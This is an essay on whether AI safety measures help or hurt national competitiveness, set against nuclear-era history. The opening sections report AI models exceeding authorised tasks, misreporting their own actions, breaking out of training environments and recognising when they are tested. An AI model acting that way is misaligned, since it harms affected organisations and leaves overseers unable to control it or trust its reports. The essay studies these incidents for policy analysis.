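# Whether safety practice and national competitive interest coincide or diverge in AI development

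## What counts as safety practice and as national competitive interest

On September 28, 2026, the American company OpenAI announced that it would hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, an AI model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had sometimes gone beyond the tasks it was authorized to perform and had sometimes reported its own actions inaccurately (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Chinese companies kept working, and ten of the largest released 16 new models that month, according to a count by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei cited in UDN's *不聽美企喊放慢？*. An engineer at one of them, DeepSeek, rejected slowing down and said he did not trust the American companies to keep advanced AI open and affordable, according to NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*.

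OpenAI's decision raises the question of whether making AI systems safe helps a country compete or holds it back, and governments and AI companies disagree on the answer. Safety practice means any measure to prevent an AI system from causing serious harm, including testing, securing, delaying or limiting models. National competitive interest is a country's interest in its economic, technological and military standing relative to rivals. The main rivals in AI are the United States and China, and American models lead Chinese ones by some months.

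OpenAI may have lost sales by withholding its model, but the United States may have lost very little. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later. Customers who wanted a new American model could get one sooner, because Anthropic happened to launch Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the day OpenAI announced that it was withholding its own, as 吕 (2026) notes in *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级*. Whether the country loses little depends, however, on the kind of safety measure, what counts as a loss, and whose loss it is.

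### Six kinds of safety practice

Every safety measure uses money, computing power or time, or reduces a system's capability. The mix differs a good deal between kinds of measure.

**Testing for dangerous capabilities** means probing a model for skills that could do serious harm. Developers tie the results to risk thresholds, levels of risk above which they must act before anyone may use the system. The higher of the two cybersecurity thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is called Critical. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), a model reaches it if, with tools and without human involvement, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them. A model also qualifies if it can plan and run a new attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. The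 testing takes staff, computing power and some weeks. A positive result can be a much greater burden, since OpenAI's rules then require safeguards during development and call for a halt to further development until the company has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard.

The tests are also becoming harder to trust. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of "evaluation awareness" than in GPT-6 Astra. A model with that trait can tell a test from real use, so a good score is weaker evidence of how it will behave once deployed.

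**Securing models against theft** means protecting the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and increasingly the model's outputs too. Training a model on a stronger model's outputs, known as distillation, lets a follower catch up cheaply. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to draw more than 16 million exchanges from its Claude model, according to NDTV Profit. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and run classifiers that flag attempts at extraction. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, Anthropic says early evidence suggests a drop of 90 to 99 percent in the data distillers harvest, but it expects attackers to find ways around the new safeguards. Hiding the reasoning also keeps it from honest customers.

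Containing a model takes much the same work as protecting it from theft. After an agent in training reached the internet in September 2026, OpenAI used "a vast amount of computing power" to run agents that searched its training environments for vulnerabilities, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI has also begun to cut off its most capable models from the internet during training.

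**Alignment research** is work on making a model do what its operators intend. It needs researchers and computing power, and it sometimes reduces the model's capability. Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* explains that GPT-6.1 Astra had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against unauthorised behaviour. Rai quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying, "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off."

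Safety work can also serve a company's commercial interests, because an agent that stays within its instructions is a better product. OpenAI advertises GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and credits changes ranging from what went into the training data to how the model's behaviour was graded. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites an internal OpenAI benchmark of computer use on which the share of misaligned outcomes fell from 18.8 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4 percent with Astra. OpenAI ran that test on its own product, so the figure deserves some caution. It seems hard to say how much of this work a company would have done anyway for commercial reasons, and therefore how much of its cost to count as safety spending.

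**Limits on use** leave a model on the market but restrict what people can do with it. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI kept the model's strongest cybersecurity capabilities for a small group of trusted testers. Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 restricts high-risk hacking requests and passes some of them to other models. Such limits also take capabilities away from legitimate users, such as a hospital security team looking for holes in its own network. A model with these limits can still be widely released. OpenAI gave GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model that also meets the Critical threshold, to all users on its Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu plans, with Astra's protections and at half the price per token of its predecessor.

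**Release delay** means holding back a finished model for safety testing while continuing to develop the next one. During the delay, the developer earns no revenue from the new model and its customers go without it, but progress inside the company need not slow.

**Pacing**, by contrast, means deliberately developing frontier AI more slowly than is technically possible, for instance by limiting computing power or the use of AI to automate AI research. This has already happened on a small scale. OpenAI paused the training of new models for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, according to Fortune (2026). The escape in September led to a second, 11-day pause, which ended on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI used both pauses to repair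 its security, a more modest aim than slowing the field down.

Release delay and pacing have very different effects for a country in a race, because a delay changes who can use the best model and when, while pacing changes how good that model is. News reports tend to call both a slowdown, and the GPT-6.1 Astra episode makes them easy to confuse because OpenAI held back the finished model while its training pause was still running.

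### Three meanings of competitive interest

People who worry about "losing to China" mean different things by it. Qian complains in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that the American debate bundles frontier capability with commercial success, the use of open models and diffusion, so a Chinese advantage in any of them becomes an argument against regulation. It helps to distinguish three meanings of "losing".

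One national competitive interest is having the most capable models before anyone else. The usual measure is how many months one country's best models are ahead of another's.

Another competitive interest is spreading AI through the economy, so that firms, laboratories and public services use it. A country can do this well even if its models trail the frontier. Chinese models took about 48 percent of developer requests on OpenRouter, a platform that offers developers models from many companies, in the week of October 5 to 11, 2026. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together took 40.3 percent, according to Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026). Much of this is due to price, since DeepSeek charges less than a tenth as much per input token as the leading American models.

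But OpenRouter covers only part of the market, and widely used models don't necessarily earn much. DonanımHaber's *Çinli yapay zekâlar kullanımda zirvedeler ama gelir üretmekte zorlanıyorlar* reports an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about $105 billion a year, and six leading Chinese companies about $11 billion. Many of the Chinese models have open weights, which anyone can download and run, so other firms can sell access to them for less than the developer does. This is a problem for the Chinese developer, but it benefits a Chinese factory that wants cheap AI and may well benefit the country too.

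The American and Chinese governments both seem to care about how widely AI is used, as well as which country leads. A memo from Fudan University in Shanghai quotes the American official Michael Kratsios promising to support industry in "making frontier AI broadly accessible to users worldwide". UDN cites Ichiro Sato of Japan's National Institute of Informatics, who expects that China will not slow down, because it emphasizes the use of AI in industry and science.

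The third meaning is military advantage, which is the hardest to observe from outside. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) describes two rival superpowers that each regard AI as critical to the contest for supremacy. Frontier capability matters here, and the link is direct in cybersecurity, because an intelligence service would value the same skill at breaking into hardened systems that OpenAI tests for as a danger. But a public ranking of models is a poor guide to military strength, because armed forces also have to adopt the technology and a state might have access to a model that the public does not.

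A single measure can help with one of these aims and hurt another. ChinaTalk's essay considers a six-month release delay by all American developers. Chinese laboratories gain a good deal from following close behind, by distilling American models, copying proven methods and buying the same training data later at a lower price. Suppose this is worth about six months of progress to them. The delay would deprive them of roughly six months of new models to learn from, and the American lead might stay the same or even grow. But American banks and manufacturers would also have to use older models for six months longer, which would slow the spread of AI through the economy. The military effect depends on whether the armed forces can use the new models during the delay.

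The essay's six-month figure is an assumption, and how much withholding a model helps the lead depends on how much Chinese laboratories learn from released models. If the new protections against distillation work as well as Anthropic and OpenAI claim, rivals learn less from a released model, so withholding it helps the lead less, while users at home lose just as much.

### The developer, the government and the country

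Arguments that safety is bad for "America" or "China" are often about the interests of someone more specific, such as a frontier developer, a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. A developer's interest in revenue, market share and its standing with investors can lead it towards more safety or less. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopoly, told Tom's Hardware that he thinks many of the companies' views on safety "are very genuinely held", but that commercial considerations also matter a lot, since strict rules could protect OpenAI and Anthropic from cheaper open-weight competitors. But a developer also has reason to skimp on safety when the harm falls on others. Economists call such harm an externality. According to The Tribune, OpenAI has had to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked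 to its agents. Those organisations bore at least some of the trouble.

American developers also have different interests, and their accounts of the national interest conflict. Twenty-five companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Google, signed a letter against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models and warned that a clampdown would leave the field to China. Anthropic did not sign, according to a discussion at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American research institute.

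A government that wants to stay in office gets credit for growth and blame for disasters during its term, while a risk that matures ten years later becomes a successor's problem. NDTV's *Despite Warnings Global AI Development Is Racing On* reports that President Trump told AI leaders that American laboratories must not slow down because "whoever wins AI, wins". Yet the White House also set up a form of advance approval for frontier models after Anthropic's Claude Mythos showed how much damage an AI hacker might do, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. Governments apparently take a risk more seriously when voters would notice the accident. China's leaders also have political motives. Sheehan notes that their early AI regulations aimed to keep the technology from disrupting existing controls on information, which served the ruling party more obviously than the Chinese public.

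The national interest is broader and longer-term than the interests of the current government or AI companies. It includes the interests of people who never buy an AI product, people who would be harmed in an accident, and people who will live with the results after the current government and companies are gone. Balance sheets and opinion polls do not measure it. The actions of governments and developers are only weak evidence of it, because each has private reasons for what it does.

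### Two senses of "coincide"

Even if a country acts on its own long-run interest, whether it should adopt a safety measure may depend on what its rivals do. The claim that safety and competitive interest coincide can therefore mean two things.

Safety practice and national competitive interest coincide in the **strong sense** when a country would adopt a safety measure whatever its rivals do, and in the **weak sense** when it would adopt the measure if its rivals did too. Any measure that meets the strong definition also meets the weak one, so the interesting cases are the measures a country would adopt only if its rivals did.

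| | If rivals adopt the measure | If rivals do not |
|---|---|---|
| Coincide in the strong sense | The country adopts it | The country adopts it |
| Coincide only in the weak sense | The country adopts it | The country does not |
| Diverge | The country does not | The country does not |

Protection against theft plausibly fits the strong sense. An American laboratory that guards its model weights keeps them from Chinese competitors and criminals, and it has just as much reason to do so if Chinese laboratories are careless with theirs. Sheehan hopes much of safety practice can work in a similar way. In what he calls "AI safety in parallel", each government reduces the risks because it believes this is essential to its own national security, "regardless of what the other does".

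Pacing looks different, at least when a slowdown is long. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in an essay quoted by Qian that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies' lead, because projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party would otherwise pull ahead. On that view, a slowdown within that lead could coincide with American interests in the strong sense, and a longer one only in the weak sense. Amodei runs a company with a stake in the answer, and his argument concerns who leads at the frontier, so it leaves open how a slowdown would affect the spread of AI or military strength.

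Developers face a similar choice among themselves. Anthropic once committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them. It withdrew the commitment in February 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reasoning, which starts from the case of one developer pausing alone.

A measure that passes only the weak test usually needs a common rule, a limit that binds all competitors at once, so that none gains by ignoring it. Countries also need a way to check on each other, since one may agree to a limit and still be tempted to break it once its rivals have complied. A later section covers formal models of technology races, which show the conditions under which such bargains hold. Sheehan thinks a binding agreement between Washington and Beijing is probably out of reach for now, but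 he sees value in talks because leaders who know nothing about the other side's precautions will assume that it takes none. That assumption would not affect a country's decision to adopt a measure that coincides with its interest in the strong sense, but it could determine whether the country slows development for longer than its lead lasts.

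## The mid-century belief that expert good practice serves the nation

The idea that a country can be both careful and strong is older than AI, and American scientists gave it an influential form at the end of the Second World War. In July 1945 Vannevar Bush, the engineer who had run the government's wartime research office, sent President Truman a report called *Science, the Endless Frontier*. Bush argued that new scientific knowledge led to better medicine, new industries and modern weapons, and that a country which borrowed its basic science from others would be "weak in its competitive position in world trade". He wanted the government to fund scientists and otherwise leave them largely alone, because he thought progress came from "the free play of free intellects" working on subjects of their own choice.

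Bush was writing about research and said little about accidents, but his argument assumes that experts who follow the standards of their profession will also give the nation what it needs. Others soon applied this assumption to dangerous technology. On this view, careful engineers will design reactors that run reliably and weapons that explode only when the president wants them to. Safety practice and national competitive interest would then coincide in the strong sense, because a country would want careful experts whatever its rivals did.

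Politicians accepted only part of this. Truman agreed that science made the country stronger, but in 1947 he vetoed a bill to create a research foundation run largely by scientists, because it put public money beyond the president's control. When Congress created the National Science Foundation in 1950, it let the president appoint the director.

Bush had also wanted the government to publish most of what scientists had learned during the war. In nuclear physics, Congress did the opposite. According to *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made whole categories of information "born secret" and gave the government a monopoly on fissionable material. The same essay describes how scientists' own earlier attempt at secrecy helped a rival. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard urged his colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear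 fission, and some journals agreed to hold papers back. In the Soviet Union, Igor Kurchatov and his colleagues noticed that the American journal *Physical Review* was printing fewer papers on fission. They took this as confirmation that a bomb was possible and pressed Moscow harder to take the possibility seriously.

### One agency to promote nuclear power and police it

The 1946 act also created the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian body that took over the bomb programme from the army. In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to build reactors, and the Commission had to help the new industry grow while making sure its plants were safe. National rivalry was one reason to hurry, since the Soviet Union connected a small reactor to its electricity grid that same year and Britain opened a larger station in 1956.

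If experts' good practice serves the nation, it makes sense for one agency to both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety. The Atomic Energy Commission employed most of the people who understood reactors, and a bad accident could have ended the industry it was trying to build. The 1954 act required "adequate protection" of public health and safety but did not define it. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history by the present American nuclear regulator, the NRC, explains that Congress left the definition to the AEC's technical judgment.

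The Commission set out its approach in a 1956 letter to Congress. Its engineers would try to identify every accident that could release dangerous amounts of radioactive material, and design and run the reactor so that such accidents were acceptably unlikely. They would also contain the reactor and keep it away from people in case an accident happened anyway. But nobody could yet calculate how likely an accident was. Engineers instead made pessimistic assumptions about a few hypothetical accidents and checked that the plant could withstand them. They never stated how much risk remained, so Congress had no figure to judge.

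By the early 1970s critics doubted that the Commission could fairly judge the industry it was promoting. In 1972 it opened hearings on the emergency systems that cool a reactor's core if normal cooling fails, and some of its own specialists testified that the evidence behind its rules was thin. Congress split the agency in 1974, giving regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and research, promotion and weapons to a separate body. Safety was only one motive, because Congress was legislating during an oil crisis and also wanted an agency that could concentrate on new energy sources.

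When an agency wants more reactors and also certifies that they are safe, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a favourable ruling reflects the evidence or the wish to build. The Commission had therefore given outsiders a reason to distrust even its sound decisions, but the split does not prove that it had approved unsafe plants.

### Starr: experts measure, society accepts

Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project and then on commercial reactors, wanted to separate the measurement of risk from the decision to accept it. In a 1969 paper in *Science*, he tried to find out what risks Americans already accepted by comparing each activity's deaths per person per hour of exposure with the average yearly benefit to the people involved. According to Quest Consultants' *Risk Acceptance Criteria or "How Safe is Safe Enough?"*, he concluded that the public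 accepts voluntary risks about 1,000 times higher than involuntary ones. Skiing is a voluntary risk, while living beside a power station can be an involuntary one.

The method's obvious weakness is that it records the risks people have put up with, which may differ from those they would accept if told the odds and asked. Starr presented the work as exploratory and did not claim to have found the level of risk society should accept.

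He and two colleagues developed the argument in 1976. They distinguished risk tolerance, the amount of risk a person or society will withstand, from the risk threshold that triggers action (Khlaaf and Myers West, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, 2025). Tolerance depends on attitudes and values, so an engineer cannot derive a threshold from physics alone.

It also depends on how a society adds up harm. Under what Starr called an individual value system, each further day of disability for the same person counts for more than the last, so disabling one person for a year is worse than disabling 365 people for a day each. A purely societal system treats the two as equal because the total number of days is the same. Today, "individual risk" usually means one person's yearly chance of death, and "societal risk" means the probability of an event that kills many people.

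Suppose one plant exposes each of 100 neighbours to a 1 in 1,000 chance of death each year, and another has a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people in a large city. Both cause an average of 0.1 deaths a year, but the first is much worse for any one neighbour, and the second could be a national disaster. An official who looked only at the average would miss this difference.

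Starr thought that autocratic governments and armies give too much weight to societal risk because they care most about the survival of the regime, while democracies use a mixture of both scales. He also thought that in a democracy the expert's job ends with measuring the risk, and he regarded experts deciding what everyone else must accept as a sign of an autocratic society. Khlaaf and Myers West object on these grounds to AI developers setting their own thresholds for military AI.

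Starr (1981), in *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, proposed that society consider an upper bound of about 1 death a year for every 10,000 people exposed, which he compared with the risks of ordinary life that people normally accept. Designers would aim for a much lower figure to allow for errors in their estimates.

The lower figure, the design target, is less clear. Starr's abstract gives it as 10⁻⁸ a year, which is 0.01 deaths per million people, but the figure in brackets is 0.1 deaths per million, which is 10⁻⁷. The NRC's history repeats the mismatch, as do Khlaaf and Myers West. The abstract also describes the target as about one-hundredth of the minimal risk from natural hazards, which would make 10⁻⁸ correct if that risk is 1 in a million a year, or 10⁻⁷ if it is 10 in a million. With either figure, the target is at least 1,000 times stricter than the upper bound.

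Other experts proposed different limits. An industry group, the Atomic Industrial Forum, proposed limiting the risk to the person most exposed to 1 in 100,000 a year. The committee of outside experts that advises the NRC suggested separate limits for individuals and for society, and gave extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once. It also proposed that a plant should spend $1 million to avert a delayed death from cancer and $5 million to avert an early death.

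The NRC held workshops with industry, universities and public interest groups before it chose a limit. Under its 1983 policy, a reactor should add no more than 0.1 percent to an average neighbour's risk of prompt death from other accidents. An American's chance of dying in an accident was then about 5 in 10,000 a year, so the limit comes to about 5 in 10 million. That is some 200 times stricter than Starr's upper bound, though the comparison is rough because the NRC had a separate limit for deaths from cancer. The choice came closer to Starr's ideal than the old Commission's unstated judgments had, since the public could at least see the number and object to it. However, presidential appointees still made the decision, rather than elected representatives.

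Starr's practical proposal relied heavily on owners' self-interest. He argued that because a reactor is very expensive, a company protecting its investment may often need to be more careful than the public would demand. He saw two gaps that a regulator had to fill. Some measures, such as a containment building or a remote site, protect the neighbours but not the plant, so an owner has little reason to pay for them. Some owners will also manage their own interest badly, so the NRC had to check that they followed good engineering and management practice. Starr also wanted plants to provide benefits to people living nearby and count these as an operating cost, which would make the owner pay for part of an externality.

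The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania illustrates both gaps. The plant's owners had strong financial reasons to avoid it, but the operators misread what was happening and let the core partly melt. The company lost a nearly new reactor, and the clean-up cost about $1 billion. The containment building did nothing to save the reactor, but it largely protected the public by keeping in almost all of the radioactive material.

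### Windscale, 1957

A government in a hurry may leave even less room for good practice than a company does. In 1946 the United States cut off nuclear cooperation with Britain, and British governments set out to build their own bomb, partly to win that cooperation back. At Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, they built two reactors, known as piles, to make plutonium. Each was a block of graphite with channels for uranium fuel. Fans blew air through the channels to cool the fuel and then out through a chimney. The design was fairly quick to build, but it exposed hot uranium and graphite, both of which can burn, to a stream of air that led straight outdoors.

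The design also had a problem that its builders understood poorly. Radiation knocks atoms in graphite out of place, which stores energy that can come out suddenly as heat. The operators learned to release it by warming the pile from time to time. Meanwhile, the government wanted to test a hydrogen bomb before an international ban on testing could prevent it. The piles therefore had to produce tritium, a form of hydrogen used in bombs, as well as plutonium, so staff loaded them with cartridges of a lithium and magnesium alloy that could burn.

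In October 1957, during one of the planned releases, the operators heated the first pile a second time because they thought the process was dying out. Their thermometers were not in the hottest places. Some of the fuel caught fire and burned for days before water put it out. Radioactive iodine drifted over the countryside, and the authorities banned the sale of milk from about 200 square miles. Estimates of the eventual cancer deaths range from a few dozen to somewhat over a hundred.

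The Windscale fire would have been worse without the chimney filters that the physicist John Cockcroft had insisted on. Construction was already well under way when he asked for them, so the builders had to put them at the top, and people at the site called them Cockcroft's Follies. The filters caught much of the radioactive dust, although they let much of the iodine through. Like a containment building, they could limit what escaped but did not make the reactor itself any safer.

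Over the following year, good practice and the national goal do not seem to have matched. Britain exploded its first true hydrogen bomb in November 1957, four weeks after the fire, and in 1958 the United States agreed to share nuclear weapons knowledge again. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan had kept the official inquiry's full report secret, partly because he feared it would shake American confidence in British competence. A government that cared only about the bomb and the alliance could have judged the haste a success.

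However, Britain never used either pile again after the accident, and people downwind were exposed to a risk that nobody had asked them to accept. Haste also doesn't explain the whole accident. The inquiry blamed the second heating and found fault with the instruments and the operating instructions. Better thermometers and a proper manual would have delayed the bomb programme very little, while redesigning the piles or shutting them down for a long investigation would have delayed it a great deal. The quick precautions therefore did coincide with the national goal, but the programme neglected them anyway. Pressure to produce plausibly left the staff little attention for either kind of precaution.

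### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

American scientists had meanwhile quarrelled over whether to build a hydrogen bomb, which would be much more powerful than an atomic bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, years earlier than many Americans had expected. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, a group of senior scientists chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, whether the United States should respond with a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. In October the committee unanimously advised against it.

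Some of the reasons were technical. Nobody had a design that worked, and making tritium for the new weapon would have taken up reactor capacity that could otherwise make plutonium for atomic bombs. The committee also objected on moral grounds to a weapon with no clear upper limit to its power. It hoped to influence the Soviet Union as well, and thought that a decision not to build the weapon would "symbolize the sincerity of America's desire to end the atomic arms race", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy*, which draws on a 1962 book by the political scientist Robert Gilpin.

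The advisers disagreed about how far restraint should depend on the Soviet Union. Six, including Oppenheimer, wanted the United States to pledge unconditionally never to develop the weapon. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted it to invite other countries to make the same pledge. The majority in effect claimed that restraint served the country in the strong sense, whatever the Soviet Union did, while Fermi and Rabi leaned towards the weak sense.

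Gilpin calls Oppenheimer's side the "finite containment" school. Its members accepted that the United States needed nuclear weapons to hold the Soviet Union back, but they were reluctant to keep building more powerful ones. Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence belonged to the "infinite containment" school, which thought an arms race was unavoidable until the two countries settled their political differences, so restraint would not remove its cause. Both men were as expert as Oppenheimer. Bush's assumption gives no guidance in such a case, because the government had to choose which group of first-rate scientists to follow.

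Truman chose to go ahead in January 1950. The early design did not work, as the committee had suspected, but Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a better one in 1951. The United States tested a hydrogen device in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable bomb in 1955.

It is still hard to say whether the advice would have served the country. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet bomb, later wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. If he was right, the Soviet Union would have gone ahead and the majority's proposal would have failed as diplomacy. But it might not have damaged American security much. Herbert York, who had directed an American weapons laboratory, argued in the 1970s that the United States could safely have waited, because it had far more atomic bombs than the Soviet Union and could have caught up soon after a Soviet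 test. York's argument depends on how quickly a country can resume work it has put aside, and he made it knowing how the science had turned out.

The advice later counted against Oppenheimer. The Commission suspended his security clearance in December 1953, and a board heard evidence the following spring. The board found him loyal but called his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. The Commission then voted four to one against restoring his clearance. The majority cited his character and associations and denied punishing him for his opinions, but the hearing had covered those opinions at length. In 2022 the American energy secretary vacated the decision and called the process flawed.

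Other scientists had similar trouble. The Federation of Atomic Scientists had some early success lobbying for civilian control of nuclear research, but the FBI and a congressional committee then smeared several of its members with selective leaks and claims of communist sympathies. Officials often refused to show the accused scientists' lawyers the relevant files, saying their release would endanger national security. After that, government advisers who favoured restraint had to weigh the risk to themselves as well as to the country. Some experts who disagree will keep quiet under such pressure, which makes expert advice a poorer guide to the national interest.

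### Locks on nuclear weapons

By 1960 the United States had stationed large numbers of nuclear weapons in Europe, some for use by allied aircraft. Members of Congress who toured the bases that year saw allied fighter planes armed with American bombs, with a lone American sentry carrying a rifle to stop a pilot from taking off without orders. The bombs might be used without authorization if an ally's government fell in a coup or a single officer acted on his own.

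Engineers at American weapons laboratories developed the permissive action link, a coded lock that interrupts the electrical path a weapon needs in order to arm. Without the right code, the signals that would set off the nuclear explosion cannot get through. The first locks were simple devices with short codes. Engineers placed later locks deep inside the weapon, so that a thief would have to take much of the weapon apart to get around them, and made them shut down after a few wrong attempts. The locks prevent unauthorized use but do little about accidents such as a fire or a plane crash, for which designers developed other protections.

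President Kennedy ordered the locks for American weapons in Europe in June 1962, but parts of the military disliked them. Commanders worried that the code might arrive late or not at all, especially if a Soviet attack destroyed the headquarters that held it. They thought a weapon that failed in war was a greater danger than one that might be misused in peacetime. Some officers also resented the suggestion that the government did not trust them. The navy kept such locks off its submarine missiles for decades, arguing that a submarine might be out of contact when the order came. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed that the air force had set the unlocking codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros until the 1970s so that nothing would delay a launch. The air force has disputed this.

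The military had a point, because any lock makes a weapon a little more likely to fail when the president wants to use it. But the locks made it more acceptable to keep weapons near the front line and in allied hands, where commanders wanted them. Good practice and the national goal matched quite well here, with a small loss of readiness. The United States would have benefited from the locks even if the Soviet Union had none.

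The United States would have benefited further if the Soviet Union had also put locks on its nuclear weapons, since an unauthorized Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Defense Department official John McNaughton described the American locks in a public speech, partly to inform the Soviets. American experts also discussed the general idea with Soviet colleagues at private meetings, but kept the designs secret. The Soviet Union later built its own controls, although it is hard to know how much the American hints influenced them.

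The political scientist Jeffrey Ding examines the episode in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), a study of when nuclear states help rivals secure their weapons. Such help creates a dilemma for both sides. The helper may reveal something about its own weapons, or make its rival's arsenal more reliable and so more threatening. The recipient may suspect that the equipment contains a hidden switch or will transmit information about its forces.

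Ding compares American dealings with four countries. In the 1960s, describing the basic idea to the Soviet Union was enough. In the 1990s, after the Soviet collapse, American and Russian laboratories worked closely to protect nuclear material in Russia. American and Chinese weapons scientists also began exchanges that decade, but the United States held back on advanced locks, and the exchanges ended after it accused China of espionage. After 2001, the United States gave Pakistan equipment and training to guard its weapons, but nothing close to the most sensitive technology.

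Ding explains the differences largely by the technology itself. A simple device can spread through a speech or a paper, because competent engineers can work out the rest. A complex one also requires practical knowledge that people pass on by working side by side. That work brings them close enough to sensitive matters that each side could learn too much, so governments allow it only if scientists in the two countries already trust one another. On his account, a shared interest in avoiding accidents is not enough to make rivals share complex safety technology.

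The explanation fits the four cases, but politics also varied between them. Russia in the 1990s was poor, wanted American money and no longer looked like much of an enemy. China was a rising power, and the espionage accusations came when many in Congress were already hostile to it. With so few cases, it seems hard to separate the effect of complexity from that of the wider relationship.

Ding's point about contact between experts still matters for policy, because trust takes years to build and a government may not know when it will need it. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security Without Diffusing Technology?* (2025) applies this lesson to AI, but warns that helping China with safety could also advance its AI capabilities. It suggests that risk management protocols and incident reporting may be safer topics than technical matters. Such contact is fragile. Rivalry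 has derailed official engagement between the United States and China on nuclear security, though experts met unofficially near Beijing in July 2026, according to NTI (2026), an American organisation that works on nuclear risks.

### Who bore the harm, what safety cost, and who decided

| Case | Who stood to suffer | Effect of safety on the national goal | Who had the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
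| Civilian reactors | Owners and neighbours | Added cost and some delay | One agency that also promoted the industry, until 1974 |
| Windscale | Mainly people downwind | Small for instruments and instructions, large for a redesign or long shutdown | The British government and its programme managers |
| Hydrogen bomb | Americans and everyone else | Would have stopped the programme | The president |
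| Weapon locks | The United States, its allies and its rivals | A small loss of readiness | The president |

It helps if the people who decide on a precaution are among those it protects. An American president had good reason to pay for locks that protected American cities and alliances, while the managers at Windscale had less reason to pay for the safety of dairy farmers. But a shared danger does not always produce restraint. Truman ordered the hydrogen bomb even though Americans had as much to fear from a nuclear war as anyone, because he thought it would be worse if only the Soviet Union had one. In such a case, restraint probably requires a rule that applies to both sides.

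How much a measure sets back the programme matters for a similar reason. A lock or a better thermometer causes little delay, so a government can adopt it without first predicting what its rival will do. Giving up a weapon requires that prediction, usually with poor information, and scientists have no special authority on how a foreign leader will act. Oppenheimer's committee knew a great deal about bombs, but its hopes for Soviet restraint were a political guess, as were Teller's doubts.

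Experts also tended to win when their advice gave more control to the person who had to approve it. The locks moved control of nuclear weapons from officers in the field to the president, and Kennedy overruled the officers. The 1949 advice would have left a president without a weapon that his rival might build. Good engineering mattered in both cases, but it cannot explain why only the locks became policy.

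A case from biology suggests that a country can give outsiders the final decision without losing its lead, though experts may fear otherwise. In 1976, after molecular biologists had drawn up their own rules for experiments that combine genes from different organisms, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, threatened to ban the work. A local review board questioned scientists from Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in public meetings twice a week throughout that autumn. In February 1977 the city adopted rules stricter than the federal ones, and Issues in Science and Technology credits the resulting trust with helping to make Cambridge a centre of the biotechnology industry. The city's two leading universities would probably have attracted the companies anyway, but months of public argument and stricter rules evidently did not drive them away.

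## The case that safety measures cost a country its lead

Strict local rules did not drive biotechnology out of Cambridge, but many people around President Trump expect strict AI rules to make the United States lose its lead. Vice President J. D. Vance made an early version of this argument at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said, according to The Washington Times (2025). He expected those who built power plants and chip factories to win.

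Vance (2025), in *Remarks*, also warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He was partly worried about competition between companies. Smaller firms face "endless legal compliance costs" under the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, and some block European users. A large company can spread such costs over many customers, so restrictions on AI would favour companies that are already dominant. But Hodges (2025), in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, quotes him as denying "that all concerns about safety go out the window".

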